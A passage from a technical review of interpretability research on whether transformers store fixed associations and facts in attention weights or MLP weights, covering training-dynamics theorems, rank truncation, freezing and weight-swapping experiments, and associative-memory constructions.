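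Which layer learns the association first matters because both layers respond to the same error. If the model gives # a probability of $p$, the gradient that raises its score is proportional to $\alpha - p$. Once the MLP layer has brought $p$ up to $\alpha$, that gradient vanishes for the value matrix too, so the value matrix doesn't learn the association even though it could have.

### How attention learns to skip the noise

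At zero initialisation, the QK weights have no gradient because the value matrix outputs zero wherever the head attends. Chen and colleagues' theorem on attention therefore starts after the MLP layer has learned to give # a probability of exactly $\alpha$.

Once the noise is accounted for, the remaining error concerns the target. Sequences whose answer is m contain more m's than other sequences do, so the value matrix learns to raise the score of m when m appears in the context. The same holds for every other possible target. The head can then reduce the loss by attending to positions that hold the answer. By the theorem, one gradient step on the QK weights gives positions just after a trigger higher scores than other positions. Among the positions after a trigger, those holding an ordinary token score higher than those holding #.

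Attention favors positions after a trigger because of the previous-token part of their vectors, which is also present when the token there is #. An ordinary token's score increases slightly because the value matrix has learned to copy that token, but # gets no such increase. In the leading terms of the proof, the increase is a factor of only $1 + 1/N$, or about 1.5% for 65 characters. The theorem thus gives the direction in which attention starts to move. The trained model's almost complete avoidance of # must come from many further training steps, which the theorem doesn't cover.

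The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an $\alpha$ of at most about 0.38, while the experiment used 0.5. The trained model also didn't follow the assumed path exactly. It first overshot, giving # a probability near 1.

More worryingly, the argument relies on # being rarer in the sequences than ordinary tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that their proof for the early phase would give the opposite result if # were more common. But in English, the generic words that # stands for, such as "the", are among the most common.

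### The same association without an MLP layer

These results would be unsurprising if attention layers could not store a fixed association. To test whether they can, Chen and colleagues studied models without MLP layers, where the attention layer's value matrix has to hold both the copying rule and the noise.

Their third theorem covers a small case with two possible targets, A and B. Attention has already found the target, and a single matrix $W$ turns it into scores for A, B and #. Training this matrix from zero always produces a sum of two parts. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it passes close to

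$$W = 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.72\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns are the inputs A and B, and the rows are the outputs A, B and #. The first part copies the input. The second part has identical columns, so it raises the score of # by the same amount whether the attended target is A or B.

For input A, the scores are 2.28, −3.72 and 1.44, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.70 for A and 0.30 for #. Without the noise part, the scores are 3, −3 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Each part has rank one, and the noise part has the smaller singular value (about 2.5, against 6), so the best rank-one approximation of $W$ keeps the copying part and drops the noise part. As training continues, the probability of # stays at $\alpha$ with the full matrix but falls towards zero with the rank-one version.

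With more possible targets, the noise still occupies a single direction, but that direction doesn't always have the smallest singular value. When it doesn't, simple truncation would remove the wrong part.

Chen and colleagues trained the two-layer transformer without MLP layers and then truncated part of the first attention layer's value matrix. Keeping 5% of the rank improved the prediction of the target only a little, and keeping 1% ruined it. This suggests that the value matrix held some of the noise association, though it was much less cleanly separated than in the theorem.

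Attention weights can therefore store the association when no other part of the model can. In the standard model, an MLP layer stores it because that layer gets the stronger signal and learns first. Small models also learned ordinary character pairs less well when attention got a larger share of a fixed number of parameters, but Chen and colleagues trained these models for only 100 steps, too few to tell whether the difference would last.

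### Which weights have to learn first

The theorems about the noisy recall task cover only the first few steps of learning. Later work suggests that QK weights also start learning late in other settings.

In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) studied a model with one attention head and a linear output layer. The model is trained to detect whether a string contains a certain symbol, and it must learn from examples which symbol that is. They proved that one gradient step on the attention weights, followed by any amount of training of the output weights, fails for at least one choice of symbol. Training succeeds for every symbol if it starts with one step on the output weights, followed by one step on the attention weights and then further training of the output weights. Until the output weights distinguish the symbol from the others, training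 gives the attention weights no useful information about which symbol matters.

The same pattern appeared in a simplified version of the copying task that induction heads solve. One output step followed by one attention step gave 100% accuracy, while one attention step followed by full training of the output weights gave 26%. The order mattered much less in a task where the model had four heads, possibly because some heads' random output weights already favoured a relevant symbol.

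Han and Ghoshdastidar's output weights combine the value matrix with the final linear layer. Their result therefore helps explain why the QK weights learn late, but not why an MLP layer, rather than the value matrix, stores the noise.

A model can also store fixed associations in a third place, the output matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores. Chen and colleagues kept this matrix at its random initial values. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) let it train in attention-only models of natural text. They proved that after $s$ small steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is close to $s\eta$ times a table of how often each token follows each other token. The value matrices grow in proportion to about $(s\eta)^2/2$ and the QK weights to about $(s\eta)^4/8$. When $s\eta = 0.01$, these three factors are 0.01, 0.00005 and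 about 0.000000001. So without MLP layers, the output matrix can learn which tokens tend to follow which well before the value matrices have changed much.

An MLP layer can also learn first when it computes something harder than a fixed association. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with a single MLP layer on sums modulo 59. Some sums used variables, such as b + 19 after b = 17. The model learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables with attention, and it used the same MLP layer for both kinds of sum. This fits Han and Ghoshdastidar's account, since looking up the value of b doesn't help until the model can add.

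None of this guarantees that the attention layer ends up with a general copying rule. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) studies a close variant of noisy recall through to the end of training. It proves that a one-layer model with linear attention approaches the best possible loss, with the MLP layer predicting the noise and attention predicting the target. But it restricts the weights in advance so that the MLP layer can write only the noise token, and it sets the strength of that association by counting examples. The proof therefore shows that this division of labour works, but doesn't show that gradient descent would arrive at it without those restrictions.

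In their experiments with unrestricted weights, several models also reached the best possible loss, including one with ordinary softmax attention, but these all failed when the target was a token that had never been a target in training. Only 4 of the 60 tokens had been targets, so a model could do well by learning to recognise those four. The restricted models, which copy any token, passed the test. In Chen and colleagues' version, every ordinary token can be a target, so a model can't use this shortcut.

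### Truncating MLP weights in pretrained models

Chen and colleagues looked for the same split between layers in real language models using LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. LASER breaks a weight matrix into rank-one parts by singular value decomposition, keeps the parts with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. In the matrix for A, B and #, keeping only the part with the largest singular value removed the noise.

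They first applied it to Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers. Given "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After they reduced the input weights of the last MLP layer to 1.25% of their rank, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. The full model's continuation, "the north of Spain", was also correct, so truncation changed which correct continuation the model preferred.

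Another test used 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the model should name Mary. After 14,000 training steps, the full model gave the right name 2.3 times the probability of "the". Truncating the eleventh MLP layer raised this ratio to 12.3. Earlier checkpoints showed that Pythia-1B learned in the same order as the small models. It began predicting "the" after about 10 steps, but started to prefer the right name only after about 2,000.

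A harder test used GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. Each cell gives accuracy before and after truncating one late MLP layer.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1% | 72.2 → 74.4% | 78.2 → 77.0% | 82.7 → 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1% | 50.0 → 50.7% | 57.6 → 55.9% | 56.0 → 53.8% |
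| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6% | 74.7 → 75.6% | 78.5 → 77.7% | 79.7 → 77.0% |

Truncation helped all three models when the prompt contained one or two examples and hurt all three when it contained four or eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may remove misleading associations. If so, more examples seem to make that removal unnecessary, and the deleted weights also did something useful. Apart from Phi-3's 10-point gain with one example, the improvements are small. The researchers searched for the best layer and amount of truncation for each task, so the improvements are closer to best cases than to typical effects.

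LASER tests only the weights that researchers choose to truncate. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched whole models for a small set of weights that could predict the next token from the current one alone, with all other weights except the embeddings and layer normalisation set to zero. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights searched were enough to match simple word-pair statistics closely. Deleting such a set from a full model badly damaged its predictions, while deleting a random set of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

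Most of these weights were in MLP layers, as Chen and colleagues' account predicts, but the largest share was in the first MLP layer rather than in the late ones that LASER truncated. The search also favoured the first MLP layer in untrained models, although the sets it found in those models matched the statistics less well. The location therefore partly reflects the architecture or the search method. Chang and Bergen suggest that larger gradients in early layers may be responsible.

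The selected weights also became less concentrated in MLP layers as training went on. By the end of Pythia-1B's training, 17.9% of them were in attention layers, mostly in the value and output matrices.

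## Freezing and swapping attention and MLP weights

If an MLP layer stores a fixed association only because it gets the stronger training signal, other weights should be able to store the association instead when the MLP layer can't learn. Freezing the MLP layer at its random starting weights is one way to test this.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of a transformer and compared the results on several tasks. In their Frozen-QK models, the query and key weights stay random and everything else is trained, including the OV weights and the MLP layers. In Frozen-MLP models, the MLP layers stay random and attention is trained. A third design, MixiT, replaces the attention weights $A_{ts}$ with a fixed random matrix, so position $t$ gives position $s$ the same weight in every text. Attention in a Frozen-QK model still depends on the text, because its scores are computed from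 the vectors at both positions using a random matrix.

### What models learn with random attention

Frozen-QK predicted web text almost as well as a standard transformer. Its loss on FineWeb-Edu was 3.15 nats, compared with 3.05 for the standard model, which therefore gave the correct token about 1.1 times as much probability. Frozen-QK also processed 24% more training samples per second. MixiT was even faster, but its predictions were noticeably worse.

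MixiT did well on tasks that don't require looking anything up in the context, such as judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews. It also learned decimal addition perfectly with 2, 8 or 16 layers. Zhong and Andreas had frozen more of the model in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, training only the embeddings and the output layer. Dong, Noci and colleagues tested that design on the same addition task, and its accuracy fell from 100% with 2 layers to about 23% with 8 or 16.

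They attribute the drop to rank collapse, which MixiT's matrix avoids. In MixiT, each position keeps its own vector and adds to it a random combination of all the vectors. The weights in this combination sum to zero, so whatever the vectors have in common cancels out of it.

### Induction heads with frozen query and key weights

MixiT can't form induction heads, for the same reason that gMLP's fixed mixing matrix can't copy from wherever the current token last appeared. Surprisingly, Frozen-QK can form them. In a retrieval task, a head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and a head in the second layer attended to the token the model had to output. These are the usual two steps of an induction head, although the weights that determine where heads attend stayed frozen during training.

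This is because an attention score, $x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$, depends on the vectors as well as the weights. In a replication included in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis describes how ordinary attention-only models use both. The first head's OV weights copy the previous token into a new part of the residual stream. The induction head's QK weights then translate it back so that the head can compare it with the current token. If the QK weights are frozen, training can adjust the first head's OV weights to suit them.

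Write $R$ for the frozen QK matrix of the induction head and $P$ for the OV matrix of the first head. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token, and $e'$ the embedding of the token just before some earlier position. The part of the score that matters is $e^\top R P e'$, which should be high when the two tokens are the same. Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RP = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

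If the first head copied tokens unchanged, the scores would be the entries of $R$, and the induction head would match A with B and B with A. But with this $P$, each token matches itself. An ordinary model can get the same product by changing $R$.

In a real head, $R$ usually has too low a rank to have an inverse, but an exact inverse isn't necessary. If $P = R^\top$, the score is the inner product of $R^\top e$ and $R^\top e'$, which are random projections of the two embeddings, and it is usually highest when the embeddings are equal. Only the embeddings come before the first head, so they must change instead, until its frozen weights pick out the previous token.

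The team also proved that one attention layer with random, frozen QK weights, followed by an MLP layer, can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs. A causal function's output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. In the proof, each head is a random function of the text, and the trained weights combine as many of these functions as needed.

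One step of the proof is too strong because it requires combinations of heads to be enough without the MLP layer. At the first position, these combinations can compute only linear functions, so the MLP layer has to supply the nonlinearity.

The theorem sets no limit on the number of heads, and with enough random heads, some will have useful attention patterns by chance. The models in the retrieval experiment had only two layers of four heads each, so there were few random heads to choose from. The training runs therefore go beyond the theorem by showing that gradient descent can adapt the surrounding weights to a few random heads, and that it arrives at a familiar mechanism when it does.

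The Frozen-QK results show that the same behaviour can persist when a different set of weights does the translation. They don't show that trained query and key weights are unused in a standard model, where Scherlis's analysis found that these weights do the translation.

### How much each model memorised

Freezing had much larger effects on memorisation. All four models in this comparison had the same width, two layers and four heads per layer. The total in the last column is bits per parameter multiplied by the number of trainable parameters.

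| Model | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 | 2.36 million |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 | 1.63 million |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 | 1.58 million |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 | 0.45 million |

Dong, Noci and colleagues conclude that MLP layers are largely responsible for memorisation, with help from attention. Frozen-MLP stored the least, but it also had the fewest trainable parameters. Freezing the MLP layers removed half of the trainable parameters, while freezing the query and key weights removed only 8%. Frozen-QK stored 3.7 times as many bits as Frozen-MLP in total, but only twice as many per trainable parameter.

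Dividing the loss in storage by the number of frozen weights even reverses the order. Freezing the MLP layers reduced storage by about 5 bits per frozen parameter, and freezing the query and key weights reduced it by about 11. The standard model stored only 3 bits per parameter on average, so its query and key weights probably did not hold 11 bits each. More likely, training them helped the other weights store more. The team similarly argues that the gain from training these weights is too large for the extra parameters alone to explain.

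Freezing may reduce memorisation by even more than these results show, because the standard model memorised everything and might have stored more if the task had been larger. However, all four models trained for 10,000 steps at the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training choices can affect what a model memorises. The researchers searched extensively over training settings and let models see each fact up to 40,000 times. In one-layer transformers, the number of facts a model could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width. Earlier studies had found roughly linear growth with the number of parameters, which Basareh and colleagues attribute to shorter training and less tuning. The number of bits a model stores per parameter therefore depends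 partly on how it is trained.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLP layers are another reason for caution. After long training, they reached 2 bits per parameter, well above Frozen-MLP's 1.13. The tasks and training differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. A frozen MLP layer also differs from a missing one because it keeps adding the outputs of a random function to the residual stream. The trained layers can use these outputs but also have to work despite them.

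### When either layer can do the work

Freezing and ablation can give opposite impressions of the same task. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) tried both on one-layer transformers with three tasks: adding 7 to a three-digit number digit by digit, counting how often each token appears in a list of ten, and addition modulo 113. The table gives accuracy for models with an ordinary MLP layer, averaged over five runs.

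| Task | Trained with attention frozen | Trained with MLP frozen | Both trained, then attention removed | Both trained, then MLP removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 7 | 100% | 100% | 32% | 12% |
| Counting | 98% | 97% | 19% | 12% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

In the first two tasks, a model can still learn with either layer frozen at random weights. But when both layers train together, the finished model fails if either one is ablated. Someone might conclude from the ablations alone that adding 7 requires a trained MLP layer, or from the frozen models alone that the MLP layer hardly matters.

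Modular addition needs a trained MLP layer in this set-up, but not trained attention. Random attention may be enough because, if it spreads over the whole input, it brings both numbers to the final position, where the MLP layer can combine them. Freezing attention even made training more reliable. All five runs succeeded, compared with three of five when all weights were trained.

When Smithline and Mascioli froze a gated MLP layer instead of an ordinary one, average accuracy rose from 4% to 59%, though it varied greatly between runs. They suggest that some random gated layers happen to provide functions that attention can use. A failure with one set of frozen weights therefore shows only that training did not find a way to work around those weights, so the 4% result doesn't prove that attention can't learn the task.

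Which layer learns the computation also depends on the architecture. In another version, the researchers split the MLP layer into four smaller networks, called experts, and sent each token through only one of them, keeping the total number of parameters about the same. After normal training on adding 7, this model got 44% of the digits right without its MLP layer, compared with 12% for the ordinary model. Attention learned more of the computation even though the split MLP layer could learn the task when attention was frozen, reaching 100%. Choosing the expert by a random, untrained rule had about the same effect (49%), so the shift doesn't depend on the experts learning to specialise.

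### Putting old MLP weights back

Freezing changes the conditions of training, whereas swapping uses weights that are already trained, so swapping is better suited to finding where a particular model stores something it has learned.

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random binary sequences, each 100 bits long. Random bits have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict the next one better than chance only by memorising. The models in the swapping experiment had one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. After 40,000 training steps, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones and trained for another 40,000. The models learned the second set much faster than the first, but forgot the first almost completely.

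Nguyen and colleagues then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights saved just before the data changed. Without further training, the combined model predicted the old sequences better than chance. They conclude that the MLP stores the sequences and that attention supplies information the MLP can use for any sequence.

The result is good evidence that the old MLP weights matter for recalling the old sequences, since putting them back restored some of what the model had lost. It is weaker evidence that the attention weights store none of those sequences. The later attention weights were also trained on the old sequences and might retain traces that only the old MLP can use. A stricter test would combine the old MLP with attention weights from a model that was never trained on the old sequences.

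Recall was also only partly restored, for at least two possible reasons. Some of the memory may have been in the old attention weights, or the later attention weights may produce outputs that the old MLP can't fully use. A toy model shows how damaging the second problem can be. Suppose attention multiplies its input by $A$, and the MLP multiplies the result by $M$, which stores the memories. If further training changes $A$ from 1 to $-1$ and flips the sign of $M$ to match, the model's outputs stay the same. But combining the old $M$ with the new $A$ gives the wrong sign every time, even though the old $M$ still stores the same memories.

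A successful swap is therefore more informative than a failed one. Nguyen and colleagues report only one of the two possible swaps. If the old attention weights also recalled the old sequences when combined with the later MLP, that would suggest that attention stored part of those sequences. A failure could still be due to the toy model's problem. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes a set-up that limits this problem by freezing attention first and then inserting an MLP that has learned new facts separately.

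### What attention passes to the MLP

To see what the attention layer contributes, Nguyen and colleagues ran the models on 1,000 sequences unseen in training. They then trained linear classifiers to identify which sequence an attention or MLP output came from. Accuracy on attention outputs passed 80% early in training and kept rising, while accuracy on MLP outputs stayed well below 50% and eventually declined.

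Guessing would give 0.1%, so the MLP outputs still carry a good deal of information about the sequence. They don't need to carry more, because the MLP only has to predict a single bit. The high score for attention shows that the layer passes on a recognisable summary of the bits so far. It isn't evidence of memorisation, since the sequences were new. Many heads read from the same few positions wherever they are in the sequence, so the MLP receives similar information at different points, which may explain why the summary is recognisable.

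The researchers also tested whether these summaries help with memorisation. Every 50 steps, they copied the model, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on new sequences. The more readable the attention outputs were, the better the copy learned. Readability also rises with model size and training time, so this correlation doesn't show how much readability itself helps. But the experiment shows that the MLP can store new sequences while attention stays fixed.

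In another test, they set the attention weights to zero throughout training, and the models failed to learn the sequences. Without attention, the MLP receives only the current bit and its position, so this failure was inevitable and doesn't show which layer stores the sequences.

These experiments also don't show that attention couldn't have stored the sequences. Every copy had frozen attention and a trainable MLP, and none tested the reverse. Frozen-MLP comes closer to that test, and it memorised 19% of its own task with only random MLP layers. But its embeddings were also trainable, so that 19% is not necessarily stored in attention.

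### Moving newly learned facts between language models

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) made more selective swaps in four pretrained language models. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about which actors had starred together, then moved chosen weights between versions of a model. They could do this at a single token position and leave the rest of the computation alone.

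Fine-tuning teaches a model the form of the task as well as the facts, so the researchers made two versions of the model to separate them. One was trained on each pair of actors in only one order, and the other on both orders. Language models that learn "A starred with B" usually can't complete "B starred with", so the first version learned the task but not the reversed facts.

In Gemma and Llama 3, the researchers moved weights from the version that had learned the reversed facts into the one that hadn't, at the last token before the answer. Moving the MLP weights and the attention output projection worked nearly as well as moving all the attention and MLP weights, but moving the MLP weights alone worked much less well. Recall at the last token was far weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so the result may not hold for every model.

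Nief and colleagues suggest that the output projection triggers recall in the MLP layers, but it might instead store part of each fact. Leaving it out of the swap would reduce accuracy in either case, so the swap shows that recall depends on both sets of weights but not what each contributes.

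## Storing facts in attention weights or in MLP weights

The value and output weights of an attention layer can store facts as well as an MLP layer can, at least in theory. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved this for a small task in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), then trained models to test whether attention parameters can replace MLP parameters in practice.

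Each sequence in the task contains one subject, such as France, and one relation, such as "capital", at random positions among noise tokens. A model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer must output the answer, Paris, at the end token. Each relation has at most $D$ possible answers, and no two relations share an answer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, the model must store $SR$ facts, one for each pair, and also find the subject and relation tokens in the sequence.

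### Facts as sums of outer products

An associative memory maps stored input vectors to stored output vectors. The simplest kind is a single matrix. Give each input $x$ a vector $e_x$ and each output $y$ a vector $u_y$, and write $f(x)$ for the output that belongs to $x$. The matrix is a sum with one outer product for each fact:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top.$$

To recall a fact, multiply $W$ by $e_x$ and choose the output with the highest score, $u_y^\top W e_x$.

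Suppose the vectors for France, Japan and Peru are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the vectors for Paris, Tokyo and Lima point along three separate axes. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

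| Input | Score for Paris | Score for Tokyo | Score for Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Peru | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every country gets the right capital. The wrong capitals also get some score, because three country vectors can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions and so they overlap.

Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative. If both the input and output vectors are random, each other stored fact typically changes a score by the product of two such inner products, or about $1/d$. With $N$ facts, these errors partly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, while the right answer scores about 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, recall therefore works until $N$ gets close to $d^2$, which is also the number of parameters in a $d \times d$ matrix. If the input vectors had to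 be perpendicular, the matrix could store only $d$ facts. The $d^2$ estimate assumes that every input has a different output, since facts that share an output interfere more.

An MLP can reduce the interference. Nichani and colleagues give the hidden neurons random input weights and choose the output weights so that, with enough neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(e_x) \approx \sum_{x'} u_{f(x')}\, (e_x^\top e_{x'})^k.$$

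Raising the overlaps to a power $k$ shrinks them but leaves a vector's overlap with itself at 1. With $k = 3$, the overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8 in the example fall to 0.216 and 0.512. An MLP with $m$ neurons can store about $md$ facts, again up to logarithmic factors, so adding neurons increases capacity without widening the residual stream.

### Two places for the same facts

Nichani and colleagues used these memories to construct two solutions to the task. In both, each attention head is assigned some of the subjects or relations. The head attends from the end token to one of its assigned tokens if the sequence contains one. Otherwise it attends to the end token itself and copies nothing, much as Huben and Morris's constructed heads use their bias token.

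The solutions differ in what the heads write. Here $H$ is the number of heads and $d_h$ is the width of each head.

| | Facts in the attention layer | Facts in the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| What the heads write | The sum of all possible answers for the subject, plus the same for the relation | The subject's vector and the relation's vector, in separate parts of the stream |
| How the model gets the answer | Only the right answer is in both sums, so it has the highest score | The MLP maps each pair of vectors to its answer |
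| Size needed, up to logarithmic factors | $Hd_h \ge S + R$ and $d \ge \max(R, D)$ | $Hd_h \ge S + R$ and $md \ge SR$ |

Given France and "capital", the attention-only solution adds one point to everything it has stored about France and one point to every capital. Paris gets both points, while the French president and Tokyo get only one each.

Both solutions need $Hd_h \ge S + R$, because attention has to distinguish every subject and relation from the noise, wherever the facts are stored. The MLP solution also needs at least as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer.

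One weakness of the attention-only solution is that it fails when relations share answers. Suppose someone was born in Paris and died in London. Both cities are on the person's list and both are possible birthplaces, so they tie. The MLP can avoid this because it responds to the pair of tokens, not to each token separately.

The attention-only solution can also need many more parameters than there are facts. Its parameter count is proportional to $SR$, the number of facts, only if there are at least as many relations as possible answers per relation. With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 500 possible answers per relation, there are 10,000 facts, but $Hd_h\,d$ must be about 505,000 before logarithmic factors.

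### Trading MLP parameters for attention parameters

To find out what training can achieve, Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers, splitting the parameters between attention and the MLP in many different ways. For each model, they searched for the largest set of facts it could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The number of facts grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, regardless of the split.

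They then fixed the task at 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 possible answers per relation (1,024 facts), and varied the numbers of attention and MLP parameters separately. Models stayed close to full accuracy when they had fewer MLP parameters and more attention parameters. But models with too few attention parameters failed however large their MLP was, which fits the requirement that attention pick out the subject and relation.

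Total capacity therefore predicts whether a model can learn the facts. Nichani and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can store facts in both layers at once. But if each layer is large enough to store every fact, full accuracy doesn't show whether the facts are all in the MLP, all in attention, or in some mixture of the two. A model has to store some facts outside a layer only when that layer is too small to hold them all.

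Nichani and colleagues' other capacity experiments vary the number of heads and the mix of subjects, relations and answers, but don't measure where the facts are stored. None of them removes, freezes or swaps a layer after training. The researchers leave to future work whether particular facts are in attention or the MLP. The noisy recall experiments suggest that the layer with the stronger early signal would store more of the facts, but this task might behave differently.

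The training data also gave every relation its own answers, so the experiments don't show whether attention parameters can replace MLP parameters as easily when relations share answers.

### Answering from the relation alone

Nichani and colleagues also analysed how a model learns facts when it can store them only in attention weights. Their simplified model has one attention head, no softmax and no MLP layer, and its token vectors are perpendicular to one another. They proved that the loss falls to zero under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

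In this model, an answer's score is the sum of separate contributions from the tokens in the sequence. Training therefore has to produce something like the attention-only construction, in which the subject and the relation each add to the right answer's score.

The model learns about relations first. Each token has a weight that determines how strongly the head attends to it and other weights that link it to answers. Each kind of weight has a gradient proportional to the size of the other, so when both start small, they grow roughly exponentially. A given relation appears in one of every $R$ sequences, and a given subject in one of every $S$. If subjects greatly outnumber relations, the relation weights become large while the subject weights are still close to zero.

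At that stage, the model's output doesn't depend on the subject. When asked for the capital of France, the model gives each capital a probability proportional to how often it is the answer. Nichani and colleagues call this a form of hallucination because the output is plausible but usually wrong.

The stage appeared in a model trained on 16 subjects and 4 relations, each with 8 possible answers. The loss started at $\log 32 \approx 3.47$ nats, the loss from guessing among all 32 answers. It then levelled off at $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, the loss from guessing among the 8 answers to the right relation, and finally fell to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this many relations and answers, so the stage can also occur in cases the theorem doesn't cover. A head with ordinary softmax and random token vectors also went through such a stage.

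### MLPs built to hold facts

The theorem about MLP memories describes how capacity grows, but its guarantee is far too weak to be useful at realistic sizes. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate that it requires as many parameters as the number of facts multiplied by at least the twelfth power of that number's logarithm. For 1,000 facts, the twelfth power is about 12 billion.

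The paper's own construction splits the MLP into an encoder and a decoder. Each answer gets a short code of $m$ numbers, made by multiplying a suitable output vector by a random matrix. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so the decoder can multiply the code by the same matrix and get a vector that still scores highest for the right answer. The code's length only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 1,000 answers to a million only doubles the length.

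The encoder must turn each input into the right code. It is a gated layer,

$$E\,\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ax)\big).$$

Dugan and colleagues choose $G$ at random and let $E$ add up groups of neurons. The output is then linear in $A$, so they can find $A$ by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per fact for each number in the code.

If the answers' vectors are reasonably easy to tell apart, the MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$ to store $F$ facts with $F$ possible answers. No design with a fixed number of bits per parameter can have a slower growth rate, because there are $F^F$ ways to assign answers to inputs, and the parameters must have at least that many possible settings.

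In experiments, these MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' construction, but MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than these constructed MLPs. Trained and constructed MLPs grow at the same rate, so an encoder and a decoder are enough to explain that rate. Trained MLPs may still work differently, and their much smaller size suggests that their weights are at least organised more efficiently.

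*MLPs are Hebbians*, published in July 2026 by several of the same researchers, gives a simpler construction. Memories built from sums of outer products are called Hebbian. The MLP computes $\phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx)$ with random matrices $A$ and $G$, and its output matrix stores the facts as a sum of outer products between the answers' vectors and $\phi(x)$. The inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ is approximately proportional to the square of the overlap between $x$ and $x'$. In the example with three countries, the overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8 would become 0.36 and 0.64. This MLP also needs about $F \log F$ parameters.

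The title refers to a more general theorem, that any MLP can be reconstructed exactly from its outputs and hidden activations on a sufficiently varied set of inputs. The reconstruction is a sum of outer products between the outputs and suitably rescaled hidden activations. This provides a way to analyse MLPs. But the theorem also holds for random weights, as does Dherin and colleagues' equivalence between a prompt and a weight change, so it is not evidence about what training has stored in an MLP's weights.

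### Getting a transformer to use the MLP

An MLP that stores every fact may still be of little use in a transformer. Attention rarely outputs exactly the vector of the relevant token, because it mixes in a little of the other tokens. This distortion grows with the number of distracting tokens. The MLP must give the right answer for the distorted vector too, so the right answer must score clearly higher than any other.

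*MLPs are Hebbians* tests this directly by combining a trained, frozen attention layer with MLPs of different widths, each trained separately on 2,048 facts. Some MLPs answered every question correctly on their own, but the combined model still made mistakes until the margin was well above zero. In another experiment, an MLP that was 100% accurate alone reached only about 90% in a transformer. Training it to match the answers' full vectors, not just to rank the right answer highest, fixed the problem.

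Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off. Rescaling the vectors to spread them out more evenly let an MLP store more facts, but a transformer could then retrieve a smaller share of them. MLPs whose outputs changed most in response to small changes in the input were the hardest to use.

Even a usable MLP doesn't guarantee that the transformer will use it, since attention might learn the facts instead. In their main experiments, Dugan and colleagues put a frozen MLP that already held the facts into a one-layer transformer and trained the attention layer around it. They made four changes to the usual design:

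- The transformer and the MLP used the same token vectors.
- The transformer had no residual connections.
- The normalisation step before the MLP stayed frozen.
- The value and output matrices of attention stayed fixed as identity matrices.

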